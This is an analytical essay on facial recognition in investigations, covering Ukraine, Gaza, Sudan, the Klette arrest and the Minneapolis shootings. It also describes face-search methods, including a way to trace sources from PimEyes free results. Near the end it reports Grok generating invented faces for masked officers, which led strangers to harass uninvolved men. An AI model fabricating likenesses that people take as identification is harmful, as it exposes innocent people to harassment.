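The cruiser Moskva, flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, sank in April 2022. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two missiles, and Russia blamed exploding ammunition and a storm. On 16 April the Russian Defence Ministry released a video of sailors lined up at a ceremony and said they were survivors. Many viewers doubted the claim, and Bellingcat checked whether the men came from the ship.

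A face search suits that question because many young Russians have had pages on VKontakte. In *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019), Bellingcat had tested the service that later became FindClone on a photo of a Russian soldier. The service took image files directly from VKontakte's server, so its results included photos from deleted, suspended and private profiles. A search could therefore still find a sailor who had closed his page, and if the old page named his ship, that would be evidence beyond the likeness.

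However, a match of this kind shows where a man served, but not when he was filmed. The ministry claimed that these were Moskva sailors and that they had survived, and the first claim could be true even if the second was false. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton had no serious doubt that the ship's captain was in the video, because his features matched, including a distinctive one on his left cheek. Sutton also found the weather in the video broadly consistent with the previous few days in Sevastopol, the fleet's home port, which supported the ministry's date.

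The strongest evidence against that date was a picture that the aunt of a 21-year-old conscript sent to RFE/RL. The broadcaster's *Photograph Of A Missing Sailor Deepens Doubts About Russia's Narrative* describes him standing in a row of sailors, in what looks like the same scene as the video. A hotline first told his mother that he was alive. Later callers told her that he was missing, and then that he had gone down with the ship. If he was in the video and died in the sinking, the footage was older than the ministry said. Relatives identified him, and relatives are much better at this than strangers. However, his parents declined to confirm that he was the man in the picture, and RFE/RL does not report a copy dated before the sinking. Such a copy would have settled the matter.

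In January 2026, almost four years after the sinking, a Russian military court said that Ukrainian missiles had sunk the ship, killing 20 of the crew and leaving eight missing, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia releases list of crew members killed in 2022 Ukrainian strike* (2026). The ministry had also counted 28 men in April 2022, but it listed one as dead and 27 as missing. *20 KIA, 8 MIA. Full list of killed and missing sailors* (2026), by the independent Russian outlet Mediazona, found that at least 20 of the men who died were conscripts, whom Russian law was supposed to keep out of combat zones. Mediazona also notes that a Sevastopol court recognised 17 of the sailors as dead in 2022, and that the records of those decisions, which a reporter would want for checking a face match, have since disappeared.

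### FindClone and the suspects in Ukraine

Two young mathematicians from Dagestan developed FindClone. A Russian journalist found out who they were by using their own service on them, AlgorithmWatch reports. On the anonymous forum Dvach, people with unused FindClone searches offered them to strangers, who sent in pictures of teenagers and stills from sex tapes. Some users looked for the VKontakte pages of women in pornographic videos and wrote to the women's families.

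Investigators of the war in Ukraine also depended on FindClone. In April 2022, a three-hour surveillance video appeared that showed men in uniform packing televisions, car batteries and an electric scooter for shipping, apparently at a courier office in Belarus. Aric Toler of Bellingcat told The New York Times (*Facial Recognition Goes to War*, 2022) that he had used FindClone to identify several of them as Russian soldiers sending loot home. Sanctions had made it hard for him to pay for the service, and he hoped to use a friend's bank card in Kyrgyzstan.

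Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, tweeted a still of one man at the counter. Fedorov called the man a special forces officer who had committed atrocities in Bucha and was sending stolen goods to his family. The video is evidence about the parcels, and a face search might supply the man's name, but neither shows that he was in Bucha. A reporter would need footage, a witness or records from the town to establish that.

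In the Bucha case that IStories investigated with the help of FindClone, the face search found the soldier's family, and surveillance camera footage linked him to the killing. By AlgorithmWatch's account, his wife objected that he was clean-shaven in the photo. She seems to have accepted that the face was his and disputed only that the picture came from Bucha. If so, her answer supported the identification more than it weakened it.

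Radio Liberty's identification of the man in headphones at Putin's Moscow rally was the most openly disputed match of that spring. Microsoft's software had given it a score of 74%. Uli Stopper, a software developer at Bosch, objected in a comment under the article that this was wrong information about real people. He told AlgorithmWatch that no algorithm could "conclusively identify" someone from a low-resolution picture in which clothing and headphones hid the mouth, jaw and ears.

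Stopper is right about "conclusively". An algorithm can still produce a useful lead from the eyes and forehead, but more strangers will match when there is less of the face to compare. The photo that FindClone returned, since deleted, showed a man with a cross around his neck on a bed with three other topless men. Nothing in that description shows who employed him, so Radio Liberty needed evidence beyond the 74% match to state flatly that he worked for the Federal Guard Service.

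### The BBC's match after 7 October

On 7 October 2023 gunmen from Gaza attacked the Supernova music festival in southern Israel. A dashboard camera recorded three of them among the parked cars, where one shot a man who had been pretending to be dead. The BBC's *Supernova festival*, published days later, reports that BBC journalists ran stills of the gunmen through a face search. One face matched pictures of a man in police uniform on the website of Nuseirat municipality in central Gaza. The journalists then compared the pictures in Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face recognition program, and got a similarity score of 94 to 97%.

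The image was poorly suited to facial recognition. Biometric Update's *BBC uses facial recognition to identify terrorist as police officer* notes that Amazon advises against headbands and open mouths. The gunman had both, as well as shadows on his face. Isabelle Moeller, chief executive of the Biometrics Institute, said users should ask where the searched photos came from and whether a qualified practitioner had evaluated the result. In a comment under the article, a reader calculated "a 3 to 6 percent chance" that the BBC had accused an innocent man. Though meant as criticism, this calculation overstates what the software can show, because a similarity score doesn't give the probability of a match.

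The police uniform shows how the man in the municipal photos was dressed, but it is not further evidence that he was the gunman. The face was the only link the BBC reported between him and the gunman. The BBC sensibly did not name him, but it did name the website, which might have been enough for readers in Nuseirat to find him.

In another investigation, the BBC looked at which groups had taken part in the attack, so it did not have to identify any individual by likeness. According to GIJN, the network of investigative journalists, the team used the insignia on headbands and uniforms to identify at least five armed groups that had trained alongside Hamas. This told readers something about who had organised the attack.

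### Three more names in 2026

In May 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further than the BBC in *Using Facial Recognition Tools To Identify October 7 Perpetrators*, which names three men. In each case the researchers began with PimEyes, a similar search engine called Lenso.ai, or both, and finished with Rekognition, which gave scores of 99.4 to 99.9%. The steps between the face search and the Rekognition comparison matter most, because a high score adds little when the search has already picked the candidate for his resemblance.

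One of the men appears in videos of the killing of Joshua Mollel at Kibbutz Nahal Oz, holding a bloody knife. The search engines found a similar face in a 2022 news photo of people mourning a family member. The caption didn't name the mourners, so the researchers searched Facebook for the dead relative's surname and found a profile whose owner looked like the suspect. FDD says the profile's name could be an alias but is probably real because of the suspect's link to the dead relative. That reasoning is circular, since the researchers had used the surname to find the profile.

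The second man appears in a photo of the abduction of Raz Ben Ami from Kibbutz Be'eri. FDD's search again led to a group photo on the Nuseirat municipality's website. It then found the Facebook page of another man in that group photo, and an account tagged in one of his pictures. The tag is useful evidence that the account belongs to the man in the Facebook picture, but it doesn't show that he was at Be'eri. FDD could not tell whether this name was an alias either. The investigations of two different attackers may have led to the same small municipal website because a search engine can only return faces from sites it has indexed. If it has indexed few sites from Gaza, the men pictured on them will keep appearing as candidates.

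The third man was in a pickup truck with the body of Shani Louk, a festivalgoer. Lenso.ai returned a match for his face on a page by Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from air strikes. The page was about an Israeli strike on a family home on 10 October 2023 that killed a man and members of his family. The match is consistent with an Israeli outlet's earlier report that the suspect died in an air strike days after the abduction. That report is the closest thing to independent support in any of the three cases, but many men in Gaza died that week. If the match is wrong, FDD has accused a dead man who cannot respond and whose closest relatives may also be dead.

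FDD introduces all three as "murderers", but the evidence against the second shows the abduction of Ben Ami, whom Hamas released the following month, and the photo of the truck doesn't show who killed Louk. In *Identifying a perpetrator of the October 7 attack*, Truzman names a fourth man on similar grounds and calls a Rekognition score of 99.9% "a result that speaks for itself". He also found a video of the man in what appeared to be the same Adidas hat, but a mass-produced hat is much weaker support than a squadron patch or a tattoo.

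### Fighters in El Fasher

On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur. Its fighters filmed themselves killing unarmed people. One gunman appeared repeatedly. Within days, the BBC's *New videos show executions after militia takes key Sudan city* identified him as Abu Lulu, an RSF fighter. A social media profile had long documented his activities.

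The BBC's account mentions no face search for him, and reporters hardly needed one because Sudans Post (2025) had already published his full name, rank and alias that August, after an earlier video of an execution. The RSF had also promised to investigate him. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Displacement, detentions, and killings following the RSF takeover of El Fasher* documents at least six recordings of him executing detainees and firing at bodies. The centre, a British research group, also worked with the BBC to confirm where one of the videos was filmed. In the BBC's *'Our job is only killing'*, an eyewitness accuses him of ordering his men to kill several people, including children.

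The RSF then announced his arrest, as Burke (2025) reported in *Sudan* on 31 October. *RSF commander linked by BBC Verify to Sudan massacre sanctioned in UK* (2025), a BBC story carried by Rainbow Radio, says that the arrest video was carefully staged and that he had not been seen in public between then and December, when Britain imposed sanctions on him. By announcing the arrest, the RSF confirmed that he was one of its men. His face linked the videos to each other, and the profile, the earlier reports and the RSF's own statements identified him.

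The Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher* (2026) identified the RSF's deputy commander, Abdulrahim Hamdan Dagalo, and other commanders in a video from the army base that his forces had just taken. These men hold power and appear on the RSF's official channels, so naming them raises few privacy questions. The centre considers it "highly likely" that the commanders at the base knew about attacks on civilians. That inference is reasonable, but identifying them in the video proves only that they were there.

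The same researchers also matched detainees across 15 videos by comparing their clothing, belongings and physical features. They concluded that the RSF had marched one large group, probably more than 700 people, from the western edge of the city towards the town of Gurnei. To prove the detention, they needed to show that the same people appeared in several places, but they didn't need to know who each person was.

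Face searches have been less useful elsewhere in Sudan. After a massacre in the village of al-Seriha in October 2024, the BBC ran images of RSF fighters through face recognition software and got no matches, but a witness recognised some of the attackers as former residents. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Kutum massacre*, reporters interviewed more than 25 witnesses about executions that RSF members had filmed. Many recognised the gunmen from the local market but couldn't remember their names. When the men have few photos online, face search is of little use, but neighbours can help identify them. Because neighbours have loyalties and grudges, reporters should interview them separately and without suggesting a name.

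### Israeli soldiers and their own posts

Many Israeli soldiers in Gaza made themselves easy to identify by posting videos of demolitions and detainees from their personal accounts. The name, friends and older photos on an account usually show who the poster is. A reporter still has to check that the poster filmed the video or appears in it, since soldiers also share one another's videos.

In January 2025 an Israeli reservist on holiday in Brazil left the country after a court there ordered an investigation into alleged war crimes in Gaza. The Hind Rajab Foundation, a Belgian campaign group that collects soldiers' posts, had filed the complaint. Within days the Israeli army tightened its media rules, barring reporters from showing the faces or full names of soldiers they interviewed, up to the rank of colonel, or linking those soldiers to a particular combat event.

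The rule protects soldiers from harassment abroad, but it also makes it harder to link individual soldiers to their actions. It can't undo what soldiers have already posted. A newsroom that follows the rule for interviews but names gunmen from Gaza based on a face search should be able to explain why it treats the two groups differently. The evidence identifying Israeli soldiers is often better because the soldiers supplied it themselves.

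### The dead, their families and prisoners

In March 2022 the American company Clearview AI gave Ukraine free use of its face search engine, which, unlike FindClone, was meant only for government users. Its database then held 20 billion images from the web, about a tenth of them from VKontakte. Stars and Stripes (2022), carrying a Washington Post report, says Ukrainian officials ran more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians in the first 50 days of the war. Ukraine's IT Army, a volunteer hacker force that takes direction from the government, said it had notified the families of 582 dead soldiers, in some cases by sending them photos of the bodies.

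In Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine uses AI to identify slain Russian soldiers* (2022), Fedorov called the messages a "courtesy to the mothers", who could then collect their sons' bodies. But he had also written on Telegram that the campaign would dispel the Russian myth of a war in which "no one dies". The exchanges that the IT Army published, which the Post could not verify, do not sound very courteous. One mother was sure the dead man in the photo was somebody else. The sender replied with a picture of a gloved hand holding her son's military papers, and the mother wrote back, "Do you want me to die?"

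The papers were better evidence than the face, because wounds and decay change a face. The Moscow Times (2022) quotes experts who warn that a man killed in battle may look very different from his smiling wedding photo. Ukrainian officials say the software often worked even on partly burned faces. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology* describes conflicting research on this, and notes that fingerprints, dental records and DNA remain the most reliable methods. Marks on the body can also help. Clayton, reporting for the BBC, describes an unidentified man found dead in Kharkiv with head injuries and a tattoo on his left shoulder. A photo of the same tattoo on a possible match's profile would be much stronger evidence than another similar face.

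Bergengruen reports in *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that by November 2023 Ukraine had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. The company says its algorithm is 99.85% accurate. That figure almost certainly doesn't apply to these identifications, because nobody has tested the software on a representative sample of battlefield photos with known answers. If it did apply, about 345 identifications would be wrong (230,000 × 0.0015), but the real number could be far higher. When a dead soldier is misidentified, a mother could be told that her living son has died.

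The Geneva Conventions require the parties to a war to try to identify the enemy's dead. A Ukrainian officer gave this as a reason for identifying dead Russian soldiers, in a CNN report quoted by Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers*. The conventions also provide for families to be told through official information bureaus and the Red Cross's tracing agency, a process that doesn't include strangers sending them photos of corpses.

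The law is stricter about publicity for prisoners. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the side holding prisoners of war to protect them against "insults and public curiosity". The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as normally ruling out the publication of images in which a prisoner is recognisable. It allows exceptions for a compelling public interest or the prisoner's vital interest, for example when his family doesn't know he is alive. A captor may therefore use a face search to confirm a prisoner's identity for its records, but publishing the result online would normally break the rule. Ukraine held news conferences with captured Russians and posted videos of them in 2022.

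The article binds states, so a newspaper that prints a prisoner's face does not breach the convention. But the reason for the rule also applies to newspapers, because a prisoner can't freely consent to an interview while his captors are in the room, and what he says may endanger him at home. Reporters can usually describe his account without showing his face or giving his name.

### Espindola's argument

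*Facial Recognition in War Contexts*, by Juan Espindola of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, considers whether Ukraine's use of the technology was justified. Espindola starts from the philosopher Cécile Fabre's argument that a country under unjust attack may spy on the attacker to protect people's fundamental rights, provided that the spying is effective, necessary and proportionate. He thinks this could justify searching for Russian infiltrators and for soldiers who have committed war crimes, but not identifying the dead, who threaten nobody. To justify identifying the dead, he appeals to a humanitarian duty to relatives, who may be unable to grieve properly while they don't know whether a soldier is alive.

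He then considers three objections. The first is that Clearview and similar companies collected people's photos without consent. Espindola accepts that this violates privacy but considers the harm moderate compared with the killing that facial recognition might help prevent. He adds that ordinary Russians may have to give up some privacy because their taxes sustain the war. This argument is weaker because VKontakte also has users in other former Soviet countries, and their faces are searched too. His main comparison of harms does not depend on it.

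His second objection is that a technology that gains a good name in a just war may be hard to give up afterwards, and that a country recovering from invasion may lack the institutions to control it. Events have supported him. By late 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had access to Clearview. One agency mentioned using it to identify drug dealers, and Fedorov spoke of extending it to customs and banking, Bergengruen reports. In Gaza, the Israeli army first used face recognition to look for hostages. The program later flagged a civilian on his way to Egypt after wrongly matching him to a list of wanted people, according to Israel Hayom (2024), citing The New York Times.

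This is a strong argument against giving officials open-ended access, but a weaker one against a search for one suspect in one killing, which an outside body could approve and record. Espindola wavers over how much it proves. Midway through the essay he says his second and third objections make the use of face recognition in war "impermissible", but he ends by leaving the balance of benefits and risks to be "decided contextually". The later view is more convincing because the objections do not apply equally to every use.

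The third objection concerns the families of the dead. Espindola borrows a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar. An army attacks enemy soldiers to remove a threat they pose, whereas someone who distresses a soldier's mother to turn her against the war is using her suffering as a tool. Most of these families did little to cause the war. Espindola concludes that the practice is psychological warfare against civilians, and the argument succeeds against the IT Army's messages. It does not rule out identifying a body so that the family can bury it, if the identification is sound and the news comes through a humane channel. Ukraine's searchable website of dead Russians, which had more than 71,000 names by November 2023, is a harder case because it lets relatives decide whether to look but also shows the names to everyone else.

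The case for using facial recognition to catch infiltrators is weaker than Espindola suggests. He discusses mistakes mainly in relation to decayed bodies, but a mistake at a checkpoint can get a living person detained or killed. He notes that the population of Lviv grew by about 400,000 in the first month of the war and that Ukrainian intelligence broke up 20 sabotage groups there. If guards had scanned every newcomer once and the software had wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would have stopped about 400 innocent people. This use is defensible only if guards respond to a match by questioning the person and checking their documents, and never arrest or shoot anyone on the basis of the match alone.

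The strongest case for identifying soldiers is the search for war criminals, since the harm is grave and the target is the person suspected of causing it. Espindola admits that the fear of prosecution deters soldiers only modestly. It may also lead them to hide their faces. A Ukrainian deputy minister told Bergengruen that Russian troops had begun wearing masks even in summer heat because they knew Ukraine could identify them. AlgorithmWatch reports that Moscow police had done much the same after activists named officers in 2019. The justification therefore rests more on prosecuting crimes already committed than on preventing new ones.

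Ukrainian prosecutors also found a use that Espindola does not discuss: searching for children whom Russia had taken from orphanages and shelters. They located 198 of them in Russia or Russian-occupied territory, partly through family photos on Russian social media. His objection about the families of the dead doesn't apply, because the search is for the child's own benefit. A mistake could still lead officials to the wrong child, but they can check a match against DNA or orphanage records before acting, and they don't need to publish the child's name or face.

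## Finding a fugitive with a public face search engine

Journalists searching for Daniela Klette already knew her name, unlike investigators in most of the cases so far. They also had an old wanted poster, but did not know what she now called herself. She was a suspected member of the Red Army Faction (RAF), a far-left German militant group that killed about 34 people between 1970 and 1991 and gave up its armed campaign in 1998. Police also suspected her and two men, Ernst-Volker Staub and Burkhard Garweg, of armed robberies between 1999 and 2016.

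The police had published Klette's face and asked the public for help, so searching for her was easier to justify than searching for a conscript or a bystander. But any woman the search found might be a stranger who looked like her.

### From the wanted poster to "Claudia"

The search began when a listener told the Berlin podcast company Undone that he had been at a party where a woman claimed to be Klette, according to the BBC's *How German podcast tracked down fugitive militant after 30 years*. The podcasters, who were making a series for the public broadcaster ARD, asked Michael Colborne, a Canadian journalist at Bellingcat, to search for her face.

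Colborne put the picture from her wanted notice into PimEyes, which returned photos of a much older woman who called herself Claudia Ivone. BusinessWorld's *Journalists used AI to trace German far-left militant well before police pounced* reports that she practised the Brazilian martial art capoeira and had been a regular in Berlin's Afro-Brazilian scene until the pandemic. Colborne later said the identification took him barely 30 minutes.

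The search was hard because the police picture shown by the BBC dates from the 1980s. A fugitive also has good reason to avoid cameras, so the index might have contained no photos of her, only of lookalikes.

Colborne ran the pictures through many other face comparison tools and kept getting the same result, but such agreement is weak confirmation. The fact that PimEyes had returned several pictures of the same woman was somewhat more encouraging. He told the podcasters, "I strongly recommend that you follow this trace," which was sensible advice because it treated the match as a lead.

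The listener's story didn't depend on a face search, but it would have corroborated the match only if he had recognised the woman from the party in the capoeira photos, and the BBC does not report that he did. The podcasters went looking for "Claudia", who seemed to live near their office, but couldn't find her. They had an alias, a hobby and a city, but no address, document or admission. They passed the finding to the authorities and released the podcast, *Legion: Most Wanted*, in December 2023. Nordic Media Days' conference announcement, *How AI helped track down the Baader-Meinhof terrorist* (2024), says that Colborne's help enabled the team "to locate Klette". This is overstated, because the team found her pictures and alias but not her.

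### The police account of the arrest

Police arrested Klette in her Berlin flat on 26 February 2024. Two months later, officials described the arrest to a committee of Lower Saxony's state parliament (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Niederschrift über die 42*, 2024). The state's police had received more than 3,000 tips about the three fugitives. One tip, from November 2023, gave an alias that Klette might be using in Berlin. Officers found nobody registered under that name at the address they were checking, and the building's managers did not recognise her photo.

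When officers finally visited, people leaving the building told them a woman resembling the one in the photos might live on the fifth floor. The name on her door was not the one in the tip, but the woman who opened it said she was the person they were looking for. She went with them voluntarily to the police station, where police identified her as Klette from her fingerprints.

A justice ministry official told the committee that the tip came from someone to whom prosecutors had promised confidentiality. She said the Canadian journalist's research ran in parallel and played no role. The tip arrived before the podcast came out, so it can't have come from a listener. But the podcasters were already at work by then, and in the week of the arrest a prosecutor refused to say whether they were the source. The promise of confidentiality makes the official account hard to check, though no published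 evidence contradicts it.

News reports have nevertheless kept crediting the search with finding her. Mackenzie (2026) writes in the Reuters story *Accused German Red Army Faction militant sentenced to 13 years* that a journalist found her with facial recognition software. More accurately, journalists found her alias before the arrest, but police say they found her by other means.

The hearing also showed that resemblance had been a poor guide. Over the years officers had followed up many reports of people who looked like the fugitives, and every one had been wrong, so they treated the visit to Klette as routine. They let her shut the door while she put her dog in another room, and then let her go to the bathroom. Police believe she used the time to warn Garweg, who escaped. A broadcast about a search can also warn a fugitive. Klette was still in her flat two months after the podcast, but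 the podcasters couldn't have counted on that.

On 27 May 2026 a court in Verden sentenced Klette to 13 years in prison for the robberies and related offences. The verdict was not yet final in mid-June, according to idowa's *Warum der Generalbundesanwalt an Klette-Anklage festhält* (2026). Federal prosecutors have also charged her in Frankfurt with two attempted murders and with taking part in three RAF attacks between 1990 and 1993. The court there had not yet decided whether to try the case.

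The parties in court dispute what Klette did, not who she is. Her lawyer told DW (*Germany*, 2026) that the items found in her flat showed she knew the robbers, but not that she was at the robberies. Klette has not confirmed that she belonged to the RAF.

### The other people in the photos

The people who practised capoeira with Klette were not wanted for any crime. A friend who had briefly shared a flat with her told German media that he learned who she was only after her arrest. Hans-Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project, a think tank, told DW he was convinced that several people in Berlin had known and kept quiet. He may be right, but a newspaper that prints his remark beside a group photo casts suspicion on everyone in it, even though the photo can't show who knew.

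Printing the photo also lets any reader search for the other faces in it. A search might reveal a person's workplace or family, and people angry about the RAF might then harass someone whose only connection to the group was a capoeira class with Klette. A newsroom can avoid most of this risk by cropping the picture to Klette or blurring everyone else.

Her friends are also potential witnesses, and a reporter may want to speak to them before an arrest. Approaching them through the studio is better than searching for their faces. The reporter should avoid telling them that "Claudia" is a suspected terrorist, because if the match is wrong, an innocent woman could lose her friends from that alone.

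### What PimEyes and its rivals offer

PimEyes began in 2017 as the hobby project of two Polish graduates. Its bots crawl websites for photos of faces, according to a 2021 Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. PimEyes does not supply names, but each search result links to the page where the photo appears, which often includes the person's name.

The company says it searches only public websites, not social media, but when journalists at the German site Netzpolitik tested its search engine in 2020, they found results from Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok. Accounts of the Klette search also differ on whether the match came from social media. DW says the capoeira studio had posted the photos on Facebook, while *Hessisches LKA testet Pimeyes*, a post on the personal blog marx.wtf, says the match was on a capoeira club's website. Either way, someone without a social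 media account can still turn up in a search because a club or an employer has posted a group photo.

In Bellingcat's tests, low-quality images often still produced results, and faces seen from the side did relatively well, but the service performed poorly when people wore masks. Each result shows the date PimEyes indexed the picture, which may be later than the date it was published. Because the index keeps changing, a failed search can be worth repeating months later.

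A free search shows the matching pictures but not the full links. Bellingcat was still able to find the source of a photo of Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan. The result showed enough of the web address to identify a newspaper, and a Google search of the newspaper's site found the photo. Hiding the links therefore gives people in the pictures only limited protection from users who haven't paid.

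PimEyes's rivals differ mainly in what they have indexed and who may use them. An investigator who finds nothing on one engine may therefore find the person on another, and someone who appears on none of them may still have photos online. FaceCheck.ID, unlike Clearview, is open to anyone, but it accepts payment only in cryptocurrency.

PimEyes describes its service as "solely for personal use", meaning that people should search only for their own faces. In 2021 it enforced this rule with a single checkbox, and Bellingcat says that nothing prevents users from uploading photos of others. A $29.99 monthly subscription that year allowed 25 searches a day, which is more than almost anyone needs for their own face. Unlimited searches cost $299.99 a month, and a calculator on the site went up to 100 million searches a month. PimEyes has since started an invitation-only service for verified organisations,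 including law enforcement and banks.

Colborne's search broke the personal-use rule, as do stalkers' searches. On the anonymous forum 4chan, PimEyes subscribers offered to search any photo that others posted. Almost all the photos showed girls and women, according to the security researcher Aaron DeVera. Some came from dating profiles, and others had been taken secretly. One user posted a collage about a teacher that included her driving licence, her home address and a picture of her in her classroom. The photos in it may not all have shown the same woman, so the collage may have exposed a lookalike as well.

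The company's anonymous director told the Post that users who search for others make "their own decision to break the rules". PimEyes also argues that the service helps people find intimate pictures posted without their consent. The company could provide that benefit without letting people search for strangers, for example by requiring a live selfie that matches the uploaded face. This check would stop most stalkers, but it would also have stopped Colborne. Reporters who want to keep the tool need to argue for an exception, such as access for vetted newsrooms, and somebody would then have to decide who counts as a journalist.

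People who don't want to be found have few good options. In 2021 anyone could ask PimEyes to remove a photo from its results, one image at a time, but blocking them all cost $79.99 a month. PimEyes also indexes pornography, and users have reported results showing performers who only resembled the person they searched for. A reporter who gets a pornographic result for a private person should not share it, even as a question to a colleague, without evidence other than the face.

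### What an upload gives away

A reporter who uses one of these services gives a photo to a company that may not disclose who runs it. Silverman (2025) sent a questionnaire to nine services for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, published by Indicator, which covers digital deception. Only PimEyes, Lenso.ai and ProFaceFinder answered it, and Faceagle replied by email. For the other five, Silverman relied on their websites, technical infrastructure and other public information. Some of the nine would not say who owned them. One was based in Iran, and one had used misleading photos of supposedly satisfied customers.

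If a service doesn't answer a reporter's questions, the reporter has only its privacy policy, which states how the service promises to handle uploaded photos but doesn't prove that it keeps that promise. Even a direct answer can be hard to check. For example, PimEyes says it deletes uploaded search photos within 48 hours, but Bellingcat says it cannot verify this.

The danger is greatest when the photo is secret. Suppose a reporter has a still from a leaked video, and the prison guard it shows is the person who leaked it. Uploading the still reveals to the company running the service that the picture exists, and a paid account may reveal who is interested in it. An employee, a hacker or a government with power over the company could then find the source. A reporter covering Iranian dissidents should not upload photos of them to a service based in Iran.

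Reporters should take similar care with victims' faces. *We tracked down the suspect of the Motherless scandal* (July 2026) reports that Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, used PimEyes to find images of eight women in a case involving the pornography site Motherless. The images helped Lakmusz connect the suspect's social media activity with the victims, but the women were not suspected of anything. Where reporters can reach a victim, they should ask her before giving her photo to another company.

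Publishing a photo creates a further risk, because PimEyes lets paying users ask for an email whenever a face they have uploaded appears on a new page. A violent former partner could set such an alert for a woman in hiding. If a newspaper then publishes a clear photo of her, he may learn from the alert where to look, even if the article changes her name.

Reporters can avoid some of these uploads. Once they have a candidate, they can compare two photos using a free face recognition program on the newsroom's own computer. Searching the web still requires an upload, but the reporter can choose a photo that is already public and crop out everyone else. If the only available photo would expose a source, the reporter should wait to search.

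### Whether the police should search too

German police called Klette's arrest a "masterpiece". At a news conference, a reporter asked, "What was their success? Listening to a podcast?", according to Newser's *AI tools located long sought militant suspect in minutes*. Colborne said it was concerning that a Canadian who spoke no German could find one of the country's most wanted suspects in half an hour. Defenders of the police replied that strict privacy laws limited police use of such tools.

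Bovermann, Fink and Mutter (2024), in *Verbotene Früchte und der Gesetzesvorbehalt in polizeilichen Ermittlungsverfahren*, argue that PimEyes processes people's biometric data without their consent, so even a private search breaks data protection law. In their view, German police had no legal power to run such a search themselves, but could usually act on a tip from someone who had run one. German courts mostly reject the American doctrine that excludes evidence derived from an illegal act. The three lawyers compare such a tip to the stolen data on tax evaders that German authorities have bought from private sellers.

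They dislike this result because the authorities were offering at least €150,000 for tips leading to the capture of Staub and Garweg, which encourages private people to run searches that the police are not allowed to run. Verfassungsblog's *Daniela Klette und die Frucht der vergifteten Maschine* (2024) proposes a stricter rule, under which courts would exclude evidence obtained through PimEyes and any further evidence it led to. Both articles appeared a month before officials told the parliamentary committee that the journalist's research had played no role. If that is true, the stricter rule would have made no difference to Klette's case, but it could still matter for Staub and Garweg, who were at large in May 2026.

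The federal government has since moved towards letting police use face search engines themselves. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, planned a security package for this in 2025. By the end of March 2026, a draft section 98d of the code of criminal procedure proposed allowing police to compare a face with databases of billions of images. Verfassungsblog's *Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch* (2026) criticises the draft for not specifying which data police may use, how reliable the software must be or who must check the matches. It also rejects the argument in its title, that journalists are allowed to do this too, because it is legally uncertain whether they are.

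The half-hour search makes the Klette case look like stronger support for the bill than it is. The search produced an alias, but by the official account the police already had one from their tipster. They then took about three months to knock on her door. A face search could have given them another reason to act sooner, but it would also have added lookalikes to the thousands of tips they were already checking.

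The better argument for the bill is that police can use population registers and fingerprints to rule out a lookalike without publishing her name. That could justify searches for people suspected of serious violence, if the law settles the points missing from the draft and requires other evidence before an arrest. Without such a law, police can still offer rewards and accept the results of searches by private individuals that no court has supervised.

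## Naming masked federal officers in Minneapolis

In January 2026, the US government withheld the names of officers who had killed two people on camera in Minneapolis. Scores of armed, masked immigration agents were in the city for an operation called Metro Surge. On 7 January, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, in her car. On 24 January, two Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers shot Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse, after he went to help a woman whom a masked agent appeared to have knocked down. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

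Officials quickly said both shootings were self-defence. Pretti was carrying a legally owned handgun, but Biesecker and VanCleave (2026) report in *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* that no footage has emerged of him brandishing a weapon or attacking agents just before he died. Bystanders' videos could help to establish what happened, but they could not easily be used to identify who had fired because the officers' faces were covered.

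### The face that Grok invented

Hours after Good's death, users of the social network X uploaded stills from a bystander's video and asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to remove the officer's mask. Grok returned pictures of an unmasked man in the same tactical gear. This practice, called AI unmasking, uses an image generator to draw the hidden part of a face, and the features it adds are invented. NPR reported in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that by late that evening one such picture was spreading with a man's name. NPR could not immediately trace the name's source.

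By the next morning, strangers were venting their anger at two men with that name, neither of whom had anything to do with the shooting. One is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the Minneapolis newspaper, who was targeted only because of his name. The other owns a gun shop in Missouri. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that the gun-shop owner resembled the man in the pictures. Somebody may have found him by running the invented face through a search engine, or the name may have come first and the likeness may be chance.

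The gun-shop owner woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, so he wrote about the experience on his shop's page. A shopkeeper is also easy to find in person, because customers need his address.

The Star Tribune responded on its publisher's behalf, saying that the officer had no known connection with the paper and that it believed it was seeing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". The paper had some reason to suspect this, because the name was its publisher's and it was covering the shooting closely. But that could be a coincidence, and the gun-shop owner's likeness to the picture suggests a more ordinary explanation.

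### Why a generator cannot recover a covered face

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who analyses digital images, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". The resulting picture may be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

The still doesn't contain the part of the face behind the mask. A generator has learned from a great many other faces which mouths and jaws tend to go with eyes and brows like these, and it draws one plausible combination. Information theory puts a limit on what this can achieve. Let *X* be the man's identity, *Y* the masked still and *Z* the picture that the generator makes from it. Since everything the generator has to go on about this man comes from *Y*,

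*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

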